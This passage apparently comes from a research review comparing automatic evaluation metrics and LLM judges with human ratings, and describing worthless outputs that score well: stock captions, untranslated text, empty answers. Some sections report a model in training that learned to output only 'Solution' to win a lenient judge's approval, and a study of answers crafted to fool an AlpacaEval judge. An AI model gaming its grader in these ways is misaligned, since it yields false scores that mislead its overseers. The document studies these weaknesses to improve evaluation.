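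Nagl and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that legal writing uses fixed language. A good answer and the model solution cite the same provisions and go through the same four steps in much the same phrases. Replacing a legal term with a synonym can also be a mistake. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec, where an "automobile" moves by mechanical force and a "vehicle" by mechanical or human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. An embedding model will probably treat the two words as near-equivalents, while a word-matching program correctly treats them as different. But lawyers may not agree on when such a change matters. Five law students rated whether simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning, and their agreement was only 0.10 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

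Fixed terms can't fully explain the high correlations on the exams either. BenGER also contains 531 short legal questions that ask for a yes or no with a brief reason. Legal terms matter just as much in these answers, but BLEU's correlation with the LLM judge's marks was only 0.13 and ROUGE's 0.25, compared with 0.58 and 0.69 on the 15 exam cases. The short answers average roughly 50 to 170 words, depending on the model, so they can't differ much in how many issues they cover. A wrong yes or no also loses many marks, however closely the rest of the wording matches. Coverage therefore looks like the main cause of the high correlations on the exams, because a long answer that works through the same problems as the model solution, under the same provisions, can hardly avoid sharing its words.

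This would also explain the failure of sentence embeddings. A single vector for a text of a thousand words or more mostly captures the topic, which is the same for all answers to one case. The models' average similarity scores on the exams ranged only from 0.70 to 0.80. Both the reviewers and the judge gave Llama 4's answers the lowest marks, yet it scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6. BERTScore, which keeps a vector for every token, ranked whole systems much better. On the 581 published exams, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the LLM judge's, the highest of any metric.

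### What the LLM judge did with overlap

Most of these comparisons use the LLM judge's marks, so a judge that favoured text resembling the model solution would make word overlap look better than it is. To check for this, Nagl and colleagues subtracted the average blind mark from the judge's mark for each of the 45 answers and correlated the difference with each metric. The correlations were −0.54 for BLEU, −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.43 for METEOR. The judge gave answers with high overlap lower marks than the reviewers did, which is the opposite of the suspected bias.

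The correlations are at least as strong with human marks, so the judge's taste can't be their source. This doesn't show that the judge discounted superficial similarity, because a judge that avoids extreme marks would produce the same pattern. It gives weak answers too much and strong ones too little, so the judge's mark minus the reviewers' mark correlates negatively with anything that rises with quality, including overlap. The averages show signs of this. Llama 4 got 20 points from the reviewers and 38 from the judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 78 and 56, although the human averages cover only one or two answers per model and the judge's cover about fifteen. The reviewers may also have given too much credit for resembling the model solution, and these data can't separate that explanation from a judge that avoids extreme marks.

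On answers by people, the judge's marks differed from the reviewers' by only 0.01 points on average, but they were off by 10.8 points on a typical answer. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, they checked whether the judge came at least as close to the other reviewers' marks as that reviewer did, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. On answers by people, the judge passed for three of the five reviewers. On answers by models, it passed for none, and none of the five other language models they tried as judges passed for more than one. Two of those five were also lenient with text from models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, marked it 18 points above the reviewers, compared with 7 points for text by people. The test had only five reviewers, so its results are tentative.

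### Idioms and essay comments

The order of the metrics is reversed in *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, in which Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to paraphrase sentences that contain an idiom. One sentence is a question about whether a friend has become "moon of the new moon night" since getting a job, meaning someone hardly anyone sees. Three native speakers rated 400 paraphrases from 0 (meaning lost) to 2 (faithful and natural), and their agreement averaged a weighted kappa of 0.65. Their ratings correlated at 0.80 with BERTScore precision, 0.74 with similarity under a Gemini embedding model, 0.72 with similarity under the multilingual embedding model LaBSE, and 0.15 with ROUGE-1.

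A good paraphrase, such as "you've been so hard to find since you started working", can share almost no words with the reference. Akter and colleagues made this problem worse by creating each reference from the original sentence and replacing only the idiom with its plain meaning. A model that copies the sentence but gets the idiom wrong can therefore score higher than one that gets the idiom right and rewrites the sentence freely.

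BERTScore's 0.80 correlation with human ratings is for single paraphrases and does not hold for the models' average scores, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. Akter and colleagues report averages for eight models, each with and without examples in the prompt. Across these 16 combinations, the correlation with the human averages is about −0.03 for BERTScore and about −0.34 for ROUGE-1. People gave their highest average, 1.54 out of 2, to Kimi K2 without examples, which had one of the lower BERTScores. GPT-OSS-20b had the highest BERTScores, but people rated it at about 0.88. Some mismatch is normal, because the automatic averages come from 1,000 sentences and the human ones from 25 per combination. But the paper names Phi-4-mini the best model for paraphrasing based on its automatic scores, even though the paper's human raters preferred two others.

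In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) found word overlap even less useful for comments on student essays. They wanted to know whether a language model makes the same points about a paragraph as the instructor did. Two graduate students scored 120 pairs of comments from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (the same point). BLEU and chrF had correlations below 0.1 with the graders' average scores, and BERTScore and two small embedding models had correlations below 0.3.

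Two examples from the annotators' guidelines show why. "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" have no words in common but get a 4. "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" get a 0, even though their first three words are the same. Comments this short contain few other words for a program to compare. Embeddings also have trouble with the second pair, because both comments are judgements of the same paragraph.

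Without a language model as judge, the highest correlation with the annotators' average was 0.67, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It reached this only when the researchers put "Semantic content of instructor feedback on a student-written paragraph" in front of each comment, which presumably moves the vectors towards what the comment means as feedback and away from its general subject. The figure is probably a little higher than it would be on new data, because the researchers chose the best of several set-ups using the same 120 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge reached 0.81. The two annotators correlated with each other at 0.76, which implies that a third annotator would also have reached about 0.81 against their average.

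The annotators scored how similar two comments were, not how good either was, so none of these figures measures quality. A comment that points out a serious flaw the instructor overlooked would get a low score, although it might be the most useful one the student receives. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues came closest to testing quality when they had a writing expert rank three sets of feedback for each of 20 paragraphs. Their full method, which splits feedback into separate points and pairs them with the instructor's, correlated with the expert's ranking at 0.84. But the expert ranked the feedback by comparing it with the instructor's comments, and the researchers had chosen feedback that their method scored near 0, 0.5 and 1, so the three sets were easy to tell apart.

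### Thirteen kinds of task in one benchmark

Differences between studies could come from the languages, the models or the raters. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 categories of task within a single Arabic benchmark. Three people marked 22 language models' answers to 254 questions for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 3. ROUGE's correlation with their marks ranged from −0.51 in creative writing to 0.54 in sequence tagging, where the model labels parts of a text, and averaged 0.11. BERTScore's correlation varied even more, from −0.63 to 0.69, while that of the LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed between 0.82 and 0.98.

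Answer length caused much of the mismatch between the automatic scores and human rankings. SILMA-9B, a small model, ranked first by ROUGE and BLEU but 18th by human judgement. When the answer to a question was "Paris", it replied with that one word, while other models wrote 25 words or more. All were correct, but the extra words lowered the other models' precision. Length had the opposite effect on the law exams, where longer answers overlapped more with the long reference solutions. Arabic grammar adds to the problem, because "book" and "the book" are different written words and don't count as a match.

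Al-Matham and colleagues then used Gemini to extract the short answer from each response before scoring. This raised ROUGE's correlation from 0.34 to 0.81 in question answering, and from −0.15 to 0.72 in program execution, where the model carries out a list of instructions. But the correlation fell from −0.39 to −0.75 in summarisation and from 0.54 to −0.24 in sequence tagging. A summary has no short answer, so extracting one probably removed part of what people had marked.

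The correlations for single categories are unreliable, especially the negative ones. In creative writing, the published average ROUGE scores and human marks of the 21 models with results correlate at about +0.6. Without the two weakest models, the correlation is about −0.5, close to the figure that Al-Matham and colleagues report. ROUGE apparently separated failing models from working ones, but among the working ones it tended to give higher scores to stories that people liked slightly less.

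### What predicts agreement

| Study | What people judged | Word overlap | Embedding metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagl and colleagues | Quality of an exam answer, with a model solution as benchmark | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.32 (sentences), 0.59 (BERTScore), 0.85 (MoverScore) |
| Akter and colleagues | Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning and sounds natural | 0.15 (ROUGE-1) | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues | Whether two comments make the same point | Below 0.1 | Below 0.3, or 0.67 with a larger model and a prefix |
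| Al-Matham and colleagues | Correctness, averaged over 13 categories | 0.11 (ROUGE), 0.13 (BLEU) | 0.18 (BERTScore) |

Word overlap with a reference is informative when a good answer has to use particular words. An exam answer must cite the right provisions and discuss the expected problems, while a paraphrase or a comment can be excellent without sharing any words with the reference. Embedding-based metrics help when the wording can vary but the meaning is fixed, as with idioms, and help much less when the content can vary too. Two good stories on the same prompt can differ in meaning, and BERTScore did no better than ROUGE on stories.

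The number of acceptable wordings is easy to estimate before choosing a metric. If two competent people answer the same question and the metric gives one answer a low score against the other, it will also give low scores to good output. Dictionary definitions are likely to fail this check, as "a rooting out" and "extirpation" did. However, the check doesn't detect problems with format. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another has very few correct answers, yet ROUGE's correlation with human judgement on that task in BALSAM was −0.30. Extracting the short answers raised it to 0.23.

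Which metric works best depends as much on the question people are asked as on the texts. Reviewers who check an answer against a model solution do something close to what ROUGE does, and word overlap had its best results on the law exams. In the essay study, both the people and the metrics measured similarity, but word overlap failed because the people were judging similarity of content.

Researchers can ask an LLM judge the same question they ask human graders, and in the legal, essay and Arabic studies they gave both much the same scale or instructions.

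## Nonsense, stock sentences and copied text that score well

All the correlations so far come from texts that people or systems wrote in earnest, so they don't show how a metric scores worthless text. A metric can rank earnest texts well and still give a high score to one that no reader could use. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers deliberately scored worthless output, and each found at least one common metric on which it did well. The same three tokens, submitted as the definition of every English word in a test set, outscored trained models. A single stock caption, used for every video, scored close to an ordinary captioning system. Untranslated German, presented as an English translation, outscored a human translator. Tests since 2024 have found some of the same faults in newer trained metrics and in LLM judges.

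### A three-token definition for every word

In 2022 the CODWOE competition asked systems to define a word they never saw, given only its embedding. The organisers wanted to know whether embeddings hold the same information as dictionary definitions, so they also banned outside data, including pretrained language models. *Semeval-2022 Task 1* (Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's three metrics. Sense-BLEU compares the output with the reference for the intended sense. Lemma-BLEU compares it with every reference for the same word and keeps the highest score. The third is MoverScore, the embedding metric that did well on the German law exams. The organisers considered no available metric fully satisfactory and urged teams to examine their output by hand too.

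Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Edinburgh at SemEval-2022 Task 1*, report that the first definitions they inspected were mostly meaningless and had a sense-BLEU of about 3 out of 100. To interpret this score, they wrote a rule that needs no model. They took the most frequent pair of tokens in the training definitions, added the most frequent single token, and submitted the result for every word. The English definition was ", or .", the Spanish "de la ." and the French ") ( .".

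The table compares this nonsense with the trained models the team also submitted. These were the organisers' baseline and the team's own design, each trained on two or three kinds of embedding.

| Language | Sense-BLEU, nonsense | Sense-BLEU, models | MoverScore, nonsense | MoverScore, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.06 | 2.47 to 3.01 | −0.004 | 0.070 to 0.104 |
| French | 2.95 | 0.11 to 2.42 | −0.176 | −0.186 to 0.026 |
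| Spanish | 2.73 | 2.06 to 3.47 | −0.032 | 0.064 to 0.101 |
| Russian | 2.65 | 3.78 to 4.91 | −0.006 | 0.085 to 0.109 |
| Italian | 1.89 | 2.09 to 6.01 | −0.164 | 0.019 to 0.107 |

In English, the nonsense beat all six models on both sense-BLEU and lemma-BLEU. In French, it had the highest sense-BLEU of any team's entry, although the organisers' own runs of their baseline scored slightly higher, at up to 3.1. In Russian and Italian, it came last.

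The nonsense also counted towards the final standings. CODWOE ranked every submission on each metric and averaged each team's best rank per metric, so a team could combine the BLEU rank of one submission with the MoverScore rank of another. Edinburgh finished second in French definition generation, helped by a first place on one metric that came from outputting two brackets and a full stop.

### How ", or ." earns its score

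Chen and Zhao's sample entry for "cocktail", as in "a cocktail of illegal drugs", has the definition "A mixture of other substances or things ." Punctuation marks count as tokens, so this reference has eight tokens and the output ", or ." has three. Two of these, "or" and the full stop, occur in the reference, which gives a unigram precision of 2/3. The output's two bigrams and one trigram do not occur in the reference, and the output is too short to contain a 4-gram. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/3), or about 0.19.

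Without smoothing the score would be 0. By Mickus and colleagues' account, the smoothing replaces a count of zero with 1 divided by the logarithm of the definition's length, which here is 1/ln 8, or about 0.48. If the missing four-token run counts as one failed match, the score is

BLEU ≈ 0.19 · (2/3 · 0.48/2 · 0.48/1 · 0.48/1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.083

or 8.3 out of 100. Only the first of the four precisions reflects anything the two texts share, and the other three come from a convention. Halving the stand-in value would lower the score to 4.9 without any change to the text, so 8.3 is only an illustration. Meanwhile a useful definition such as "several ingredients mixed together" has no token in common with the reference, and its unigram precision is 0.

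The brevity penalty lowers the nonsense's score most when definitions are long. It multiplies the score by about 0.51 for a reference of five tokens and 0.05 for one of twelve, so most of the nonsense's average must have come from short definitions. These are common; in the English sample the organisers annotated, about a third had six words or fewer.

Chen and Zhao then checked how much of a real model's score came from the same source. They removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "of" and "or") from both the references and their model's definitions for the 200 English sample entries. Sense-BLEU fell from 3.31 to 0.39, and to 0 when they also switched off smoothing.

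The first drop is strong evidence that matches on punctuation and function words had produced most of the score, though any text's score would drop somewhat, because shorter texts have fewer long runs to match. The final 0 is weaker evidence. With stop words removed, the definition of "cocktail" is "mixture substances things", which has no run of four words, so without smoothing even a perfect copy would score 0.

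Lemma-BLEU also inflates scores for words with several reference definitions. It keeps only the best match among them, so a poor definition has more chances to match one. With the team's best kind of embedding, words with several definitions averaged 4.34 and words with only one averaged 2.82. Chen and Zhao call this result illogical, since a word with several senses should be harder to define.

### Were the models as bad as the nonsense?

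Chen and Zhao offer two readings of their result. Either BLEU is uninformative here, or the models' definitions were as bad as the nonsense.

The models wrote bad definitions. Chen and Zhao's own review found most of them inaccurate. Mickus and colleagues report that another team, BLCU-ICALL, checked 200 of its definitions by hand and judged 52 per cent irrelevant and 23.5 per cent too vague. An irrelevant definition is no more useful than ", or ." and may be worse, because a reader could believe it.

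That leaves about a quarter of BLCU-ICALL's definitions with neither fault, whereas every definition in the nonsense entry was useless. Yet BLCU-ICALL's best English sense-BLEU was 3.1, the same as the nonsense after rounding. So both readings are partly right, because the models were poor but better than the nonsense, and English BLEU did not reflect the difference. In Russian and Italian, where the better models scored between 4.6 and 6.0, BLEU did separate them from the nonsense. The problem is therefore worst for scores near the level that chance matches can reach, and finding that level requires submitting a worthless entry.

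In four languages, the nonsense got a lower MoverScore than every model's output. In French one model scored even lower, but its sense-BLEU was 0.11, so it had probably failed to learn the task. Chen and Zhao suggest that the nonsense scored low because it wasn't fluent or didn't match the meaning of the reference.

The rest of their results make the first explanation more likely. One of the three kinds of embedding recorded only a word's spelling, and the organisers included it as a baseline that should carry almost no meaning. The Edinburgh model trained on these spelling embeddings had the highest English MoverScore of the six, 0.104, compared with 0.098 for the same design trained on embeddings that reflect how words are used. A system trained only on spelling embeddings can learn to write something that looks like a definition, though seldom the right one. MoverScore may have detected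 only that ", or ." doesn't look like a definition. That makes it useful for catching nonsense, but not for judging whether a fluent definition fits its word.

### One caption for every video

Image and video captions offer even more chances for accidental matches, because datasets often have several references per item. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched the training captions for the single sentence that scored highest on BLEU when used as the output for every test item. They did the same with a set of everyday dialogues, where the system has to write the next reply.

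| Test set | References per item | Sentence used throughout | BLEU, against a strong model's | CIDEr, against a strong model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD, videos | up to 41 | "A man is playing" | 30.6 / 47.9 | 0.15 / 0.78 |
| VATEX, videos | 10 | "A man is working out in front of a group of people" | 14.0 / 39.1 | 0.05 / 0.73 |
| Flickr30k, photographs | 5 | "A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building" | 12.2 / 27.1 | 0.07 / 0.58 |
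| COCO, photographs | 5 | "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 9.1 / 34.4 | 0.07 / 1.06 |
| DailyDialog, replies | 5 | "Where do you want to go?" | 3.8 / 6.2 | 0.04 / 0.10 |

The caption "A man is playing", used for all 670 test videos, scored 64 per cent of the strong model's BLEU. Its METEOR score was 23.4, just below the 24.3 of an older captioning system that used the videos as input.

Two features of BLEU explain much of this. First, BLEU credits a word sequence that occurs in any of the references. With up to 41 captions for one video, at least one is likely to contain "a man is", perhaps even when most people wrote "someone" or "a boy". Second, BLEU's brevity penalty, which lowers the scores of short outputs, is normally based on the reference closest in length to the output. Among 41 captions, one or two will probably be very short, so a short output may lose little or nothing.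 Caglayan and colleagues note that their sentences almost never occur as complete captions in the test set. "A man is playing" presumably matched the beginnings of longer captions, such as those that go on to name an instrument.

The number of references is only part of the explanation. On the dialogue set, with five references, the stock reply also got 61 per cent of the strong model's score, mainly because the strong model did so badly. Real systems in CODWOE also did badly, scoring barely above chance.

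The stock caption did much worse on CIDEr. On MSVD it got only 19 per cent of the strong model's score, because CIDEr gives little weight to word sequences that occur in many captions. A stock caption did better on BERTScore. For the videos with Chinese captions, one sentence about a man in black dancing in a room scored 0.531 on the development set, where a trained baseline scored 0.597.

Caglayan and colleagues used the test references to choose the stock sentences, which gave those sentences an advantage. A team that could use only the training captions would probably have found a slightly weaker sentence. So 30.6 is an estimate of what a determined cheat could get, but a system that learned to write safe, common captions would benefit from the same weaknesses without anyone intending to cheat.

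A second experiment in the same work measured how much common words affect each metric. Caglayan and colleagues scored one set of human captions for the COCO photographs against the other four and got a BLEU of 19.95. They then replaced every "a" with a meaningless placeholder, which affected 16.7 per cent of the tokens, and BLEU fell to 9.20. When they replaced the same number of randomly chosen content words, BLEU fell only to 13.63, although the captions lost far more of their meaning. Part of the difference may arise because articles are spread evenly through a sentence, so each missing one breaks several word sequences. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered BLEU by only 0.33.

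BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.413 when the content words were missing, but only to 0.480 when the articles were missing. So an embedding metric can weight meaningful words more heavily than BLEU does and still score one vague sentence too highly.

### Untranslated text as a translation

A metric that uses no reference can't reward accidental matches with one, but it has a different weakness. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics by damaging good texts in many ways and checking whether each metric's score fell. The translation test used 1,000 German passages, mostly single sentences, each with two human translations into English. One set of translations served as the output to be scored and the other as the reference.

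The copy-source test replaced the English output with the German source text. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that compares the output only with the source, gave the untranslated German an average of 0.126 and the human translations 0.114. On 100 longer Chinese passages from public talks, it gave the copied Chinese 0.073 and the human translations 0.062. The gaps are small, but any translation metric should score untranslated text far below human translations.

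He and colleagues trace the fault to the multilingual language model inside COMET-QE. The model places texts with the same meaning close together whatever their language, so that COMET-QE can compare a German sentence with an English one. A copy of the source matches its meaning exactly, and COMET-QE does not check which language the output is in. The ordinary version of COMET also compares the output with an English reference, and its score fell from 0.531 for the human translations to −0.079 for the copied German.

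Copying also raised scores on some metrics for summaries. When the "summary" was the whole news article, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, since a full article contains a good match for almost every token in a reference summary. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177 and the F-score fell as well, which a researcher who reports only recall would miss.

BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' tests on translation, even though newer metrics usually correlate better with human judgement. A metric can correlate well with human judgement without being resistant to worthless output, and vice versa. He and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, so that one can catch what another misses, and running a program that identifies the language of each output.

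### The same faults in newer trained metrics

Adding a reference protects against copied German but only partly against the wrong language in general. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tested COMET-22, a later version that uses a reference. One commercial system's Russian translations scored 0.853, and the same system's Ukrainian translations still scored 0.797 when substituted for the Russian ones. That fall of 0.056 is more than three times the difference that human judges would probably confirm, but it is very small for a whole test set in the wrong language. Chinese translations in place of the Russian ones scored 0.536, higher than the 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source.

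*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* also tested COMET on files of empty lines. BLEU and chrF score an empty translation 0, but COMET-22 gave the Chinese–English file an average of 0.374, compared with 0.803 for real translations. For five of the 1,977 Chinese passages, the empty line scored higher than the real translation. That is too few to distort the averages, but a program that uses COMET to choose among candidate translations could occasionally pick a blank. COMET-22 probably wasn't trained on any empty translations, so it didn't learn that people would score them 0. The researchers advise setting the score of empty or wrong-language output to 0 before averaging.

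The most direct recent test of translation metrics is *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), a challenge set submitted to the 2025 WMT metrics task. It included the output of six weak Japanese–Chinese systems whose training was stopped early. The worst system produced repetitive text that was almost complete nonsense, yet UvA-MT, a new metric, scored it about as high as the strong systems competing at WMT. Two other trained metrics, COMETKiwi-22 and MetricX-25, also had trouble ranking the weakest systems correctly.

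A likely reason for UvA-MT's failure is that it scores a translation by how probable each token is according to a language model, Google's Gemma 3. In 2022, He and colleagues showed that such scores favour worthless text made of common phrases. They strung together random choices from the ten most frequent four-word sequences in a Wikipedia collection and measured the perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict the text. It was 4.5 for the strings of phrases and 25.6 for real paragraphs. Repeating the end of a paragraph thirty times also lowered it, because each repetition is easier to predict than the last. UvA-MT uses a much newer model and also uses the source text, but a repetitive system would benefit from the same fault. N-gram counts rewarded frequent phrases in a similar way in CODWOE.

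Some metrics also still misjudge translations when the output or the source is empty. Knowles and colleagues paired 40 real Japanese source texts, ranging from single punctuation marks to full passages, with empty translations. MetricX-25 gave many of these translations scores in the middle of the range it used for real systems. Polycand-2, a descendant of COMET, did the same for some passages of Chinese text presented as translations of an empty source, where the correct output would have been empty.

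The language test used 18 Japanese passages that should have been translated into Chinese. Each had two faulty translations, one entirely in English and the other in a mixture of English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English version higher for 16 passages, and COMETKiwi-22 and UvA-MT each did so for 17. All the older metrics with access to a reference, including BLEU and COMET-22, scored the mixture higher every time, so the requested language evidently had little effect on the other three metrics' scores. However, a bilingual reader might also prefer clean English to a mixture. The test also doesn't show whether these three metrics would score English above a correct Chinese translation, because it didn't include one.

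A prompted language model has an advantage here because the prompt can state the target language. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives this as a reason to expect fewer such errors from its own LLM judge. The only prompted model in Knowles and colleagues' main results, mr7.2.1, scored the mixture above the English in all 18 cases. It also gave its lowest score to every text with an empty source, but it put some empty translations of full passages in the upper half of its range.

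These samples are small and mostly involve one language pair. Knowles and colleagues describe the language test as a first trial. They ask developers either to run such tests before releasing a metric or to state that they haven't tested it on poor translations. WMT's *Task description* for the 2026 competition again invited challenge sets and listed the one by Knowles and colleagues as an example.

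### LLM judges that accept a blank answer

Outside translation, researchers have tested LLM judges with answers that contain even less than ", or .". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they came across the problem while using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to train another model. The model in training stopped answering questions and wrote only openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

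They then tested judges systematically on five sets of mathematical and general questions. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to say whether the response was correct. They used ten responses that contain no answer, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word for "Solution" in several languages, so any "yes" was an error. They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well some of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses.

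| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues (7B) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

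Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses, a failure that can't be seen from the agreement scores alone. Claude 4 Sonnet was nearly perfect on one set of general questions but accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7 per cent of the problems in a high-school mathematics set.

Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge was given only the response and the correct answer, greatly reduced the errors in mathematics. On primary-school arithmetic, the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. When the prompt included the question, the judge may have checked whether the correct answer solved the problem and then credited the response with that answer. On one set of general questions, the same change reduced the error rate much less, from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. Asking for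 reasoning before the verdict and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on the arithmetic questions from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent.

All of these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for the best current ones. To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from ordinary solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. The retrained judge rejected all ten test responses almost every time, although none was among the added examples, and its agreement with people was as high as GPT-4o's. The original judges' training data probably contained too few worthless answers, a problem similar to COMET-22's with empty lines.

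Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same answer to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with another model's. Answers containing only self-praise or a request to win won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. An answer designed to confuse the judge won 86.5 per cent after an adjustment for length, while the best verified real model won 57.5 per cent. No human judge would have chosen that answer. The experiment tested one old judge against an intentional attack, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary systems get undeserved scores.

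A judge can reject worthless answers and still be a poor judge. The smallest model in Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B, accepted fewer of the empty responses than any larger Qwen2.5 model, but its agreement with people was only 0.10. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers need separate evidence that a judge is useful for their task. Its 102-row study passed one whole group of checks but missed both strict thresholds for usefulness.

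## Definitions that repeat the word they define

A circular definition is harder to catch than an obviously empty one such as ", or .", because it is usually fluent, grammatical and true. One model defined "kurkul" as "a kurkul". This is correct, but a reader can't learn from it that a kurkul was a rich (or supposedly rich) peasant in the Soviet Union. In *Mark my Word*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2019) explain that dictionaries should avoid such definitions because people who look up a word presumably don't know what it means.

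Models that generate definitions have regularly repeated the word being defined since the task began. In a sample of 200 definitions, Noraset and colleagues found about ten that did this, such as "to make a precise effort" for "precise". *Mark my Word* reports a rate of 4.4 per cent. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2025) reports between 11 and 27 per cent for newer models trained on Russian. These studies used different languages and rules for counting, so the figures don't show a trend.

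### Why the score doesn't fall

BLEU, chrF++ and BERTScore compare the generated definition with a reference definition. They don't take the headword as input, so they can't detect when the generated definition repeats it.

The model in *Definition Modeling: To model definitions* (Segonne and Mickus, 2023) defined "obsolescence" as "The state or condition of being obsolescent." The reference, from Wiktionary, begins with "the state of being obsolete" and then explains that this means "no longer in use; gone into disuse; disused or neglected". The table compares the model's definition with three invented ones. Punctuation marks count as tokens, and the BLEU scores use sacreBLEU's default smoothing.

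| Definition | Tokens shared with the reference | Word pairs shared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state or condition of being obsolescent. | 6 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 4.4 |
| The state or condition of being purple. | 6 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 4.4 |
| The process of going out of use. | 4 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 2.0 |
| The state of no longer being in use. | 9 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 9.1 |

The circular definition scores more than twice as high as the more informative "The process of going out of use." The circular definition's matches are "the", "state", "or", "of", "being" and the full stop, which would fit thousands of other nouns equally well. BLEU treats a repeated headword like any other word missing from the reference, so replacing "obsolescent" with "purple" leaves the score unchanged.

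BLEU gives higher scores to definitions that share words with the reference, whether or not they are circular. The last definition in the table isn't circular, but it scores highest because it uses the reference's words.

chrF++ does react to "obsolescent", but in the wrong direction. The word shares the letters "obsole" with "obsolete" in the reference, and all 21 character sequences within those six letters count as matches. "Purple" would earn much less.

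### Eight hundred definitions rated by hand

Segonne and Mickus wanted to know how much a model needs to understand about a word to define it. They trained BART, a small language model by today's standards, on definitions from the English Wiktionary. The model received a sentence with the headword marked and had to write the definition. They then annotated 800 outputs, 50 from each quarter of the BLEU range in each of four sets of words.

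They rated each definition's fluency and factuality from 1 to 5, with full marks for factuality if it gave all the relevant facts and no others. They also marked whether each definition followed a pattern, using only words with little meaning of their own and words related in form to the headword, such as "resembling or characteristic of clacking" for "clacky". Of the 800 definitions, 36.5 per cent followed such a pattern, and 10 per cent copied the headword outright. These shares would probably be lower for everyday vocabulary, because two of the four sets contained only rare words, which the model defined by pattern more often.

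BLEU scores did not differ significantly between definitions with and without a pattern (p = 0.262), but human ratings did, and they favoured definitions with a pattern. If we draw one definition of each kind at random, the one with a pattern has about a 62 per cent chance of receiving the higher factuality rating and a 58 per cent chance of receiving the higher fluency rating, with ties split evenly.

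Some of this advantage is deserved, because taking a word apart often gives the right meaning. "Not entertainment" is an accurate definition of "nonentertainment", and it got 5 for factuality. But "a kurkul" got 3, the middle of the scale, although it contains no information. Neither scale measures whether the definition explains the word in other terms, so a circular definition can do well on both. People can recognise a definition that repeats the headword when asked about it, but their ratings on these scales don't reflect it. On 200 definitions that two people annotated, they agreed well on whether a definition followed a pattern, with a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.37 for factuality.

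The comparison is limited because it puts "nonentertainment" and "kurkul" in the same group. The study does not report separate ratings for the 10 per cent that copied the headword, and their ratings might well be lower than those for patterns in general.

Segonne and Mickus also trained a model on sentences from which they had removed the headword. The table shows the BLEU scores for three sets of test words, sorted by how often each word occurs in a sample of 5 million web documents.

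| Occurrences of the headword | BLEU, headword shown | BLEU, headword removed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 9.13 | 5.72 |
| 1 to 5 | 11.15 | 5.11 |
| None | 10.85 | 4.85 |

The model scored higher on rare words than on common ones when the sentence included the headword, the opposite of what one would expect if it relied on the words' meanings. Without the headword, scores for rare words fell by more than half, to below those for common words.

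For common words, removing the headword also deprives the model of whatever it learned about the word in earlier training. That can't explain much of the drop for words that never occur in 5 million documents. For those words, the model mostly lost the spelling, from which it could recognise a familiar base and ending. Over half of its BLEU score on the rarest words therefore seems to depend on recognising these parts.

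### Whether embeddings reward a related word

An embedding metric might even reward a circular definition. "Obsolescent" is close to "obsolete" in spelling and meaning, so BERTScore should give it more credit than "purple" and perhaps more than "going out of use".

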